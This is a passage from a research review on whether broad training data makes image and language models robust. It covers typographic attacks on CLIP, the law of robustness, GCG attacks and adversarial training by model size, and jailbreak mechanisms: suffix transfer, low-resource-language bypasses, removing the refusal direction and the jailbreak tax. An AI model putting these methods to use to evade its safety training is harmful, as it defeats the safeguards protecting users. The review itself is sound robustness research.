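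They also tried the reverse, keeping the varied pictures and removing most of the language. They trained a network on the images alone from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned photos, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

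The amount of training data can't explain the result either, because earlier work had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways produced no real gain. Other models that learned by matching and separating images, but were trained only on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause.

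*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a larger pool of models. CLIP models trained only on the captioned ImageNet photos typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets, much like ordinary classifiers.

This supports the comparison version well for natural shifts, because it separates the effect of data variety from the effects of data quantity and training method. However, Fang and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

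### A problem with the measure

Effective robustness can mislead when it is used to compare models trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the usual calculation uses ImageNet as the standard test for every model, even those not trained on it. A CLIP model's ImageNet score understates how well it does on images like those it was trained on. The score predicted from it for new images is therefore too low, which makes the model's actual score look impressive.

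They showed this by changing the standard test. With ImageNet as the standard, models trained on YFCC-15M seemed more robust than ImageNet models. With a test set drawn from YFCC-15M, the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted the accuracy on new pictures from both scores at once:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

where x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y is its accuracy on pictures like those in the other training set. The apparent advantage of models trained on LAION, a large web collection, fell from an average of 5.96 points to zero. For YFCC-15M it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

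Broad data still help on the corrected figures, which show CLIP labelling more artistic renditions correctly than an ImageNet classifier does. But a model that is simply good at two kinds of picture would be expected to do about as well, so CLIP's success can be explained without a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images.

This fits the coverage version of the breadth hypothesis, as does some evidence from RoZ. Wang and colleagues searched part of CLIP's likely training data for near-copies of the test pictures. Removing the matching pictures from ImageNetV2 lowered CLIP's accuracy, which suggests that it had benefited from seeing similar images. Removing matches from a set of artificially restyled photos raised its accuracy.

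*Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied shifts that were rare in CLIP's pretraining data. Even a mild shift of this kind could hurt CLIP models adapted to a new task more than it hurt models trained from scratch. Further training on the same shift greatly improved the CLIP models' robustness. The coverage version predicts these results, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that breadth gives a general resistance to change.

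### More data or bigger models?

RoZ compares only two levels of breadth. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 image models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tests them on six groups of altered pictures: random changes in colour and contrast, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the photo, pasted-in objects, common corruptions such as blur, and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R.

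The study calls these black-box attacks, but none of them uses gradients to search for the worst change to a particular photo. ImageNet-R is a natural distribution shift, not an attack. The results are better evidence about visible disturbances than about computed perturbations.

Models with more training data had a lower average attack success rate (ASR), in percent:

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

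Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a fall of about 3 points. However, the models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(number of training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers the success rate by about 13 points according to the first formula, but by only 2 points according to the second. A tenfold increase in model size is associated with a 12.5-point drop.

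Training data may still matter. With 36 models and two correlated causes, how much each cause contributes is uncertain, and the models also differ in design and training method. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust.

The formulas also include the number of images but not their variety, which is what the breadth hypothesis is about. This omission matters because the largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million curated images. DINOv2 is a family of models from Meta that learn from images without captions or labels. The best SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, came close to that rate only with about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of image-text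 pairs collected from the web caused this. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model on curated and uncurated data.

Three ResNet50 models trained on masked photos learned to handle masks of new shapes but not masks in new colours. KataGo's extra training on rings had a similar limit.

### When a written word changes the label

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts a misleading word in the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the attack in 2021, when they found that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label attached to it. The attack needs no gradients or access to the model, and people can easily see the change. Writing "taxi" beside a clock doesn't change what the object is, so this is a capability attack.

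RoZ tests this attack on CLIP's ResNet50 and, as a control, on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a random wrong class at eight places on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photos. The CLIP model answered with the printed word 40.42% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 22.6%. The ImageNet model answered with the printed word 0.03% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 68.7%, probably because the letters covered parts of the object.

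In the study, CLIP's average accuracy across this test and a similar one on CIFAR-10 was 34.7 points lower than that of the ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 result is less informative because four words cover much of such a small picture, and the comparison ResNet50 scored only 13.9%, barely better than guessing among ten labels. But that ResNet50 chose the printed word just 8% of the time, compared with 99% for the CLIP version.

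CLIP is vulnerable here because it can read. It is trained to match pictures to their captions, and on the web a word that appears in a picture often appears in the caption too, so reading the word helps find the match. Learning to read helps an ImageNet classifier far less, so the printed word is mostly irrelevant to it. The SNLI classifiers had a similar weakness, having learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction, but CLIP learned its false cue from very broad data.

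This is the clearest case in which the narrower model is harder to fool. It is also a problem for the coverage version, because pictures containing words are common on the web. The coverage version can be defended by pointing out that pictures whose words contradict their contents are rare, but this defence requires defining kinds of input very narrowly.

But broad training doesn't always make image models harder to fool. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photos of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. With the note's text covered, most models were right nearly every time. With the word visible, the average accuracy of 99 CLIP-style models fell by 26 percentage points, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

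Ten of these models had the same architecture and training method but different data, and their accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%. One trained on a large unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the image-caption pairs in that collection that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches, scored 71.2%. Because OpenAI's CLIP can recognize written words, the filter probably favoured pictures that contain the words of their captions. But filtering the same collection for captions that mention ImageNet classes raised the score to 91.8%, so narrowing the data made the problem worse in one case and slightly better in the other. What a model learns from the data about written words seems to matter more than how broad the data is. A model could also do well on this test because it never learned to read properly.

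Researchers can weaken the effect without retraining the model. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (small components of a transformer) that carry information about written words and suppressed them. This improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general image recognition by no more than 1%. The result supports the view that the weakness comes from a specific learned ability, but a model modified this way may be less useful for reading signs or documents.

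Models that combine an image encoder with a language model sometimes read the word and still name the object. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use an OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the score was 58.4%, and with a 34-billion-parameter one, it was 84.9%. The handwritten words lowered GPT-4o's score by less than 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 8. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0%.

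## Do larger language models resist attack better?

Larger language models resist some attacks better than smaller ones, but the benefit is unreliable. In one comparison, the benefit was large on one task, absent on another, and reversed over part of the range on a third. Training on attacked inputs protects models of every size, and larger models learn more from each attacked example.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines tasks where larger vision-language models do worse than smaller ones. It notes that the larger models were typically trained on more data, so if a larger model withstands an attack, the cause may be its size, its data or both. Zimmerli and colleagues found that attacks on image models succeeded less often as size increased, largely regardless of training method.

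### The law of robustness

Theory gives a reason to expect small models to be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than just to fit them.

Suppose a model f has p parameters and learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Its sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant,

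L = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

which is the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, over all pairs of inputs. If a classifier answers "yes" whenever its output is positive, and its output for a photo is 0.5, an attacker has to move the photo by at least 0.5/L to change the answer. That distance is 0.5 if L = 1, but it may be as little as 0.01 if L = 50.

The law applies to any model that fits its training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, such a model must have

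L ≥ √(nd/p)

With d = 100, a model with one parameter per example has a sensitivity of at least about 10. Lowering this minimum to 1 takes 100 parameters per example.

The proof works by counting. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a function with low sensitivity has nearly the same output for almost every input, so its chance of matching the labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

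Isoperimetry is the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant on the data. It holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some noise, that a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly, and that no parameter is enormous.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real images, though they call this highly speculative. MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, but the pixels vary together, so the effective dimension is much lower. If it is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust model needs roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3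 million. The two ranges overlap, but the tenfold uncertainty in the dimension makes overlap easy to get, and the jump came below the predicted minimum. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were training to resist attacks had at most about 1 billion. Insufficient size alone might therefore explain why robust ImageNet models did not exist.

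The law sets only a minimum sensitivity, and a large model may be far more sensitive than that. At a fixed model size, the minimum doubles when the amount of training data, n, quadruples. The formula has no term for variety, although more varied data may have a higher effective dimension, which would raise the minimum further. The law therefore supports enlarging models as their data grow, but not the idea that varied data itself makes them robust.

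### Later versions of the law

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the assumption about the data's distribution. They proved a smaller minimum of √(n/p), without the factor d, for any data within a bounded region. About one parameter per example might then be enough, and they point out that models with 10 million to 100 million parameters can already fit ImageNet robustly. Those sizes are a thousandth of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, so the forecast depends heavily on what one assumes about images.

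Wu and colleagues also proved a second minimum, of order n^(1/d), that adding parameters cannot lower. They conclude that very large datasets hurt robustness, and suggest that shrinking the training set may sometimes help. But this minimum grows extremely slowly with n unless d is small. If d = 100, for example, it would take 10¹⁰⁰ examples to reach 10, ignoring constants.

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying the classifier's scores by ten also multiplies the constant by ten without changing any answers. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore used the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. They proved that a classifier needs on the order of nd parameters to keep this distance large while fitting its training data almost perfectly. In their experiments on small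 images, the distance grew with the width of the network and then levelled off. However, the networks were only about 50% accurate on new CIFAR-10 photos.

Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to language models, which they describe as large enough to reach almost zero training loss. This is doubtful for pretraining. The largest Pythia model, for example, saw about 25 tokens per parameter, so it cannot have memorised most of its training text. The law is more relevant to fine-tuning, where a large model learns from a small set of labelled examples.

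Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization, which means withstanding attacks on new examples as well as training examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a first connection. It recovered the n^(1/d) minimum for smooth functions in general. For functions with small errors, the minimum also depended on how far the attacker may change an input. Neither result includes the number of parameters, which would enter only through a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The paper contains no experiments.

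### Attacking models of different sizes

Howe and colleagues tested the effect of size directly in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models are research models all trained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, and the study used sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family from Alibaba, tested at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

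The researchers fine-tuned each Pythia model on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks. The models had to detect spam (Spam), classify film reviews (IMDB), pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations (Helpful and Harmless), check whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch), and decide which of two words is longer (WordLength). Qwen2.5 did only the first four tasks. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each input.

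On IMDB, the attack succeeded on almost every review against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more resistant on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

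Differences in ordinary ability are unlikely to explain the Spam result, because even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the unaltered emails correctly. The results for Helpful and Harmless are less informative. No model reached 75% accuracy on either task, where guessing gives 50%, so many of the answers were probably only narrowly correct and easy for an attack to change.

The low success rate on IMDB also depends on a deliberately short search of ten steps. Howe and colleagues chose the strength of the attack for each task so that it would neither always fail nor always succeed. With more compute C, the success rate s rose smoothly, roughly following

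log₁₀( s / (1 − s) ) = a · log₁₀ C + b

If a = 1, ten times as much compute raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%. The slope a was often smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. But on Spam, larger Pythia models had steeper slopes under BEAST, an attack that does not use gradients. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to break, while the number of steps was similar across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

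### Training larger models against attacks

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. They still needed more compute in total, because they use more to process each example. Large models that started out more robust kept their advantage during this training but did not extend it.

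Model size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. The models had trained against tokens added at the end of the input. When the researchers instead inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection on Spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. Larger models seem to learn a somewhat more general defence, but it still depends on where the attack appears, as it did with Jia and Liang's retrained reading system.

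Training on a weaker attack, which used random tokens, gave the opposite pattern. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can gain something just from seeing strange endings, whereas larger ones already handle these and need harder examples.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute?

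To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On Spam, the relationship was roughly

A = k · Dʳ

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's, and r was below 1 at every model size. If r were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their compute, the attack success rate therefore rises. The defender did even worse when the attacker used a new method or put the tokens in a new place.

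The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. For the same amount of compute used in defence, a larger model took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it. Part of the shift occurs because each step of an attack takes more compute to run on a larger model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of model size on jailbreaks also depended on the attack method. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed 20-fold for a gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold for a less compute-intensive attack based on templates.

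The forecast that defenders will eventually win is tentative. It extends trends measured on simple classification tasks to much larger models, and it assumes attackers will not find a more efficient method. It also compares the compute a defender uses for a whole course of training with the compute an attacker uses to alter a single input.

### Newer studies of scale

Studies from 2026 also disagree about the effect of model size, partly because they add different kinds of text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised a model's internal score for a wrong word in that text. With a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the increase fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. With a random word, such as "Calculator", the increase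 grew from 0.82 to 1.97.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from their input and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word contains no claim to reject. This explanation cannot fully account for attacks with nonsense suffixes, because the larger Pythia models resisted those much better on IMDB.

*Fragile Thoughts* also found that the benefit of size depends on what is wrong with the text. For arithmetic errors in the working, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 0.19 on a robustness scale where 1 means no loss. For unnecessary extra steps, the gain was only 0.006, because small models already handled them well.

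Larger models did worse in a test in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Models had to translate, edit or otherwise process documents that contained three stray notes, such as "Output as JSON". To pass, a model had to complete the task correctly and treat the notes as part of the document, without obeying any of them, so a small model could not pass just by failing to understand the document. With reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66% of the tests, while the largest (235 billion) passed 38%.

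Su and colleagues think larger models read too much into the notes and mistake them for commands. Nobody optimised the notes to cause errors, so the test measures ordinary distraction rather than the worst an attacker could do. Further training that rewarded correct responses improved the results by up to 15.5%, which suggests the weakness comes partly from how developers train large models to follow instructions.

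Several other studies compare only three sizes, which makes a trend hard to establish:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Inserted sentences fooled larger models more often, but the middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust overall.
- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into unusual tokens. The loss of performance shrank from 14.65% to 10.84% between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and most of the improvement came by 8 billion.
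- *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that misleading words in images tend to work better on larger models, because one of the two larger models was the most vulnerable in seven of ten settings. Chance alone would give about that result, since two of the three models count as larger.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) covers 21 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt. Robustness to altered prompts grew with the models' capacity, but only among those with at least 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts. Even this group had exceptions, such as a 1.3-billion-parameter model that tolerated less alteration than a 590-million-parameter model from the same family.

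### Separating size from data

The larger Pythia models resisted the attack on IMDB better, and since all Pythia models trained on the same data, the breadth of that data cannot explain the difference. Size alone can evidently make a model more robust on some tasks. In a study where larger models also train on more data, researchers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of breadth.

Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 is less informative. Robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5, which Howe and colleagues attribute partly to its narrower range of sizes. They suspect that its training set also contributed, since it has 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as Pythia's. Perhaps more data gives small models some of the robustness that would otherwise require more parameters.

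The comparison cannot test that idea, because the families also differ in design and later training. Larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training text, so 60 times as many tokens may not provide 60 times the variety. Alibaba has not published how many tokens each model saw. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion for the smallest and 10.5 trillion for the others, which would mean the smallest model had the most data. The results do show that attacks still work on models with very large training sets, which counts against the sufficiency version of the breadth hypothesis.

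Kukreja and colleagues' results separate the effect of size from that of the amount of training data somewhat better. Their main models came from the Cerebras-GPT family, whose developers trained larger models on more text. The same two trends appeared in the Pythia family, where models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, so the trends probably come from size.

*TokSuite* (2025) compared two models of the same design, one trained on about 100 billion tokens and the other on 170 billion. The model trained on more data scored slightly higher on ordinary text (0.86 versus 0.84), but its average loss on altered text was also higher (0.24 versus 0.22), so the extra data did not make it more robust. The alterations tested how well models cope with unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, not with an attacker's search for errors. The extra text also came from the same mix of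 sources, so it added little variety.

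## Do these attacks test the breadth hypothesis more directly than jailbreaks do?

In principle, capability attacks test the breadth hypothesis more directly than jailbreaks do, because a jailbreak can succeed while everything the model learned from broad pretraining still works. The advantage is smaller in practice because many published capability attacks exploit a narrow component attached to a broad model, or use changes that no natural dataset would contain.

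### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks have two main causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that a refusal would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. If the other training outweighs the safety training, the model complies. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove this conflict, because a bigger model trained the same way still has it.

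The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers less ground than pretraining. A model may learn from the web to read an unusual text format that never came up in its safety training. It can then understand a harmful request in that format without having learned to refuse it. On this account, a jailbreak exposes narrow safety training in a broadly pretrained model.

If that is right, greater ability can make a model easier to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests into one such format. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of them and mostly failed to understand the rest, while the more capable GPT-4 complied with 34%. This seems a poor reason to doubt the breadth hypothesis, since GPT-4 was able to read the format.

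Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained either model, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. Later studies of open models test mismatched generalisation more directly.

### Is safety training the narrow part?

Chatbots often answer harmful requests written in less common languages when they would refuse the same requests in English. This may be because they detect harm poorly in those languages, or because they detect it but have not learned to refuse.

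*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared these explanations in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl. In six languages that each make up less than 0.1%, including Swahili and Khmer, they refused 43.9%.

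The researchers then looked for a sign of harmfulness inside the models. Using only the ten common languages, they averaged a model's internal activations over harmful requests (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N). The difference between the averages gives a direction:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A request's harmfulness score is how far its activations point along v. This score still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages, well above chance even in the worst case. But harmful requests scored lower there than in common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

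A correction based on these scores, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Pretraining had evidently extended much of the concept of harm to languages with little text, but later training had not extended refusal as far.

This may not hold for every language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extracted similar directions from Qwen2.5-14B, adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the languages of an earlier study. Directions from languages where the model's safety training at least partly worked also controlled refusal in many other languages, but directions from the languages where it worked worst did not reliably control refusal in any language. A badly set threshold may therefore not be the only problem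 in these languages.

Comparing models with the same pretraining gives a more direct answer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model on conversations that included answers from Meta's own chat version. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, compared with none for Meta's version. But models trained for safety only by imitating examples, including this one, were much easier to jailbreak than Meta's, which had also learned from human preferences. Both Llama 2 models had the same pretraining, so its breadth can't explain the difference between them.

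### Do jailbreak suffixes work on every model?

If one jailbreak worked on every broadly pretrained model, the common cause might be pretraining, since each developer does its own safety training. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that nonsense suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, which led many researchers to regard such suffixes as universal.

Meade and colleagues tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer between models, using 13 open models, and found that transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes worked on several models that had learned safety only from examples, but rarely on those trained with human or AI preferences. They did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. The researchers reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

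Later work suggests that attacks do transfer between models, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. A suffix was more likely to work on new requests if it moved the model's activations far from the direction associated with refusal. Requests that strongly activated this direction before a suffix was added were harder to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less. These results fit the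 narrow-layer account, because success depends mainly on how an attack affects refusal.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that the weakness lies deeper. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared how the models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours and measured the overlap between two models' lists G and G′ as

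|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

An overlap of 0.4 means that 40% of the pairs on either model's list are on both lists. When the overlap was high, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other.

Similar models often come from the same developer and may share safety training, so this correlation alone proves little. The researchers therefore trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitators also became more likely to work on the originals, although the imitators had never seen how the originals responded to harmful requests.

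This is good evidence that jailbreaks exploit more than isolated gaps in safety training. It doesn't show that broad pretraining causes or fails to prevent the weakness, because none of the models had narrow pretraining. It is also consistent with safety training mattering a great deal, as it clearly did in the Llama 2 comparison.

### Why an error on a task is more direct evidence

Whether a refusal is correct depends on the developer's policy, which may differ between companies and change over time, whereas 66 × 53 has the same answer whoever built the model. A model that answers a borderline request may be following its policy, or the policy may be unclear. Scoring adds further doubt, since Angell and colleagues found that weaker automated judges often counted harmless responses as successful jailbreaks.

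Capability attacks also target the skills that broad training is meant to provide. The breadth hypothesis predicts that a model trained on varied text will read an unusual sentence correctly, so a misreading is evidence against the hypothesis. It does not predict whether the model will refuse a request it reads correctly.

Evidence from inside the models supports this distinction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training. The researchers replaced activations one position at a time to see which ones determined whether a model judged a statement true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps of influential activations before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much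 the same, while the direction associated with refusal changed.

Refusal also seems easy to separate from other abilities. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing, with little effect on its other abilities. A failure that leaves those abilities intact gives little evidence about how robust they are.

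The comparison with Go supports the same conclusion. KataGo's training rewards winning, and the ring attack makes it lose. A misled image classifier likewise fails at the task it was trained for. A jailbroken chatbot, however, may be following instructions, as it was trained to do, at the expense of another trained task.

### Objections

One objection is that refusal also depends on pretraining. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three models before their chat training and found that they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In two of the models, the direction associated with refusal in the chat version also controlled refusal in the version without chat training. Chat training apparently strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

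Commenters on the post suspected that these models refused requests because their training data had been filtered or contained text from other chatbots. That can't explain all the refusals, because LLaMA 1, whose training data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. But its refusals were often of a different kind, with replies that it did not understand or was unable to help.

Jailbreaks can reveal something about pretraining, but a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. Aziz and colleagues had to examine the models' activations to find out which had happened. An incorrect sum is less ambiguous, though the cause may still be an instruction rather than poor arithmetic.

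Another objection is that many capability attacks don't exploit weaknesses in the broadly trained part of the model either. The attack on DistilBERT targeted a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, and that narrow training may have introduced the weakness. The suffixes that made Jev answer incorrectly in one format left its answers in another format correct, so they too may have exploited something superficial and left the underlying ability intact. Attacks on LLaVA mostly exploit its CLIP encoder, so they provide little evidence about the robustness of the language model behind it.

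This objection rules out only some experiments. CLIP is itself broadly pretrained, so an attack on it does test breadth, as long as the conclusion is about CLIP and not about the language model, Vicuna. Zero-shot attacks on CLIP and Qwen2-1.5B involve no classifier fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. Xu and colleagues found their triggers in the pretrained RoBERTa model, before anyone had chosen a task.

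Unlike the ring attack on KataGo, pixel attacks use patterns that don't occur in natural data, however varied. They are a fair test of the sufficiency version of the hypothesis, but they can't refute the coverage version, which predicts that they will work. Handwritten labels and distracting sentences are closer to the ring attack, because both occur naturally and people can understand them.

Text attacks have their own problem because a model may reasonably treat added text, such as CatAttack's question about 175, as information from the user. If the model defers to that hint, its failure resembles the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues describe in jailbreaks. The fact about sleeping cats is the cleanest test of ability because it avoids this ambiguity, but it gave the weakest evidence of a failure, with no measurable effect on DeepSeek R1's accuracy.

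### Measuring refusal and ability separately

A single experiment can measure both kinds of failure. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems, and then jailbroke them. They recorded how often the model answered and how often those answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

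tax = (A₀ − A_J) / A₀

Here A₀ is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and A_J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Suppose a model originally gets 90% of questions right. After a jailbreak, it answers 80 out of 100 and gets 60 of those right. The jailbreak has overcome refusal on 80% of the questions, A_J is 60/80, or 75%, and the tax is (90 − 75)/90, or about 17%.

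The researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse math, and it then refused 99.6% of school-level problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, it correctly solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a 91% relative drop from its original accuracy of 93.9%. On the hardest competition problems, the same jailbreak caused a relative drop of more than 80% from an original accuracy of 44.5%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how well a jailbreak overcame refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

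Those figures are for a model that had been told to refuse, not trained to. Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse. To test real safety training, they reworded math problems around subjects such as bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to answer them. Its accuracy under jailbreaks was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded around harmless subjects such as unicorns.

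The largest losses are uncertain evidence about ability because the most damaging method uses another language model to rewrite the request, and the rewriting may have removed information needed for the solution. If the rewriting changes the numbers in a problem, a wrong answer isn't a capability failure. Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version that told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged.

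Newer models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size among Llama models. The two studies used different jailbreaks, and Zhu and colleagues counted only the best of ten ways of asking each question, which lowers the measured loss.

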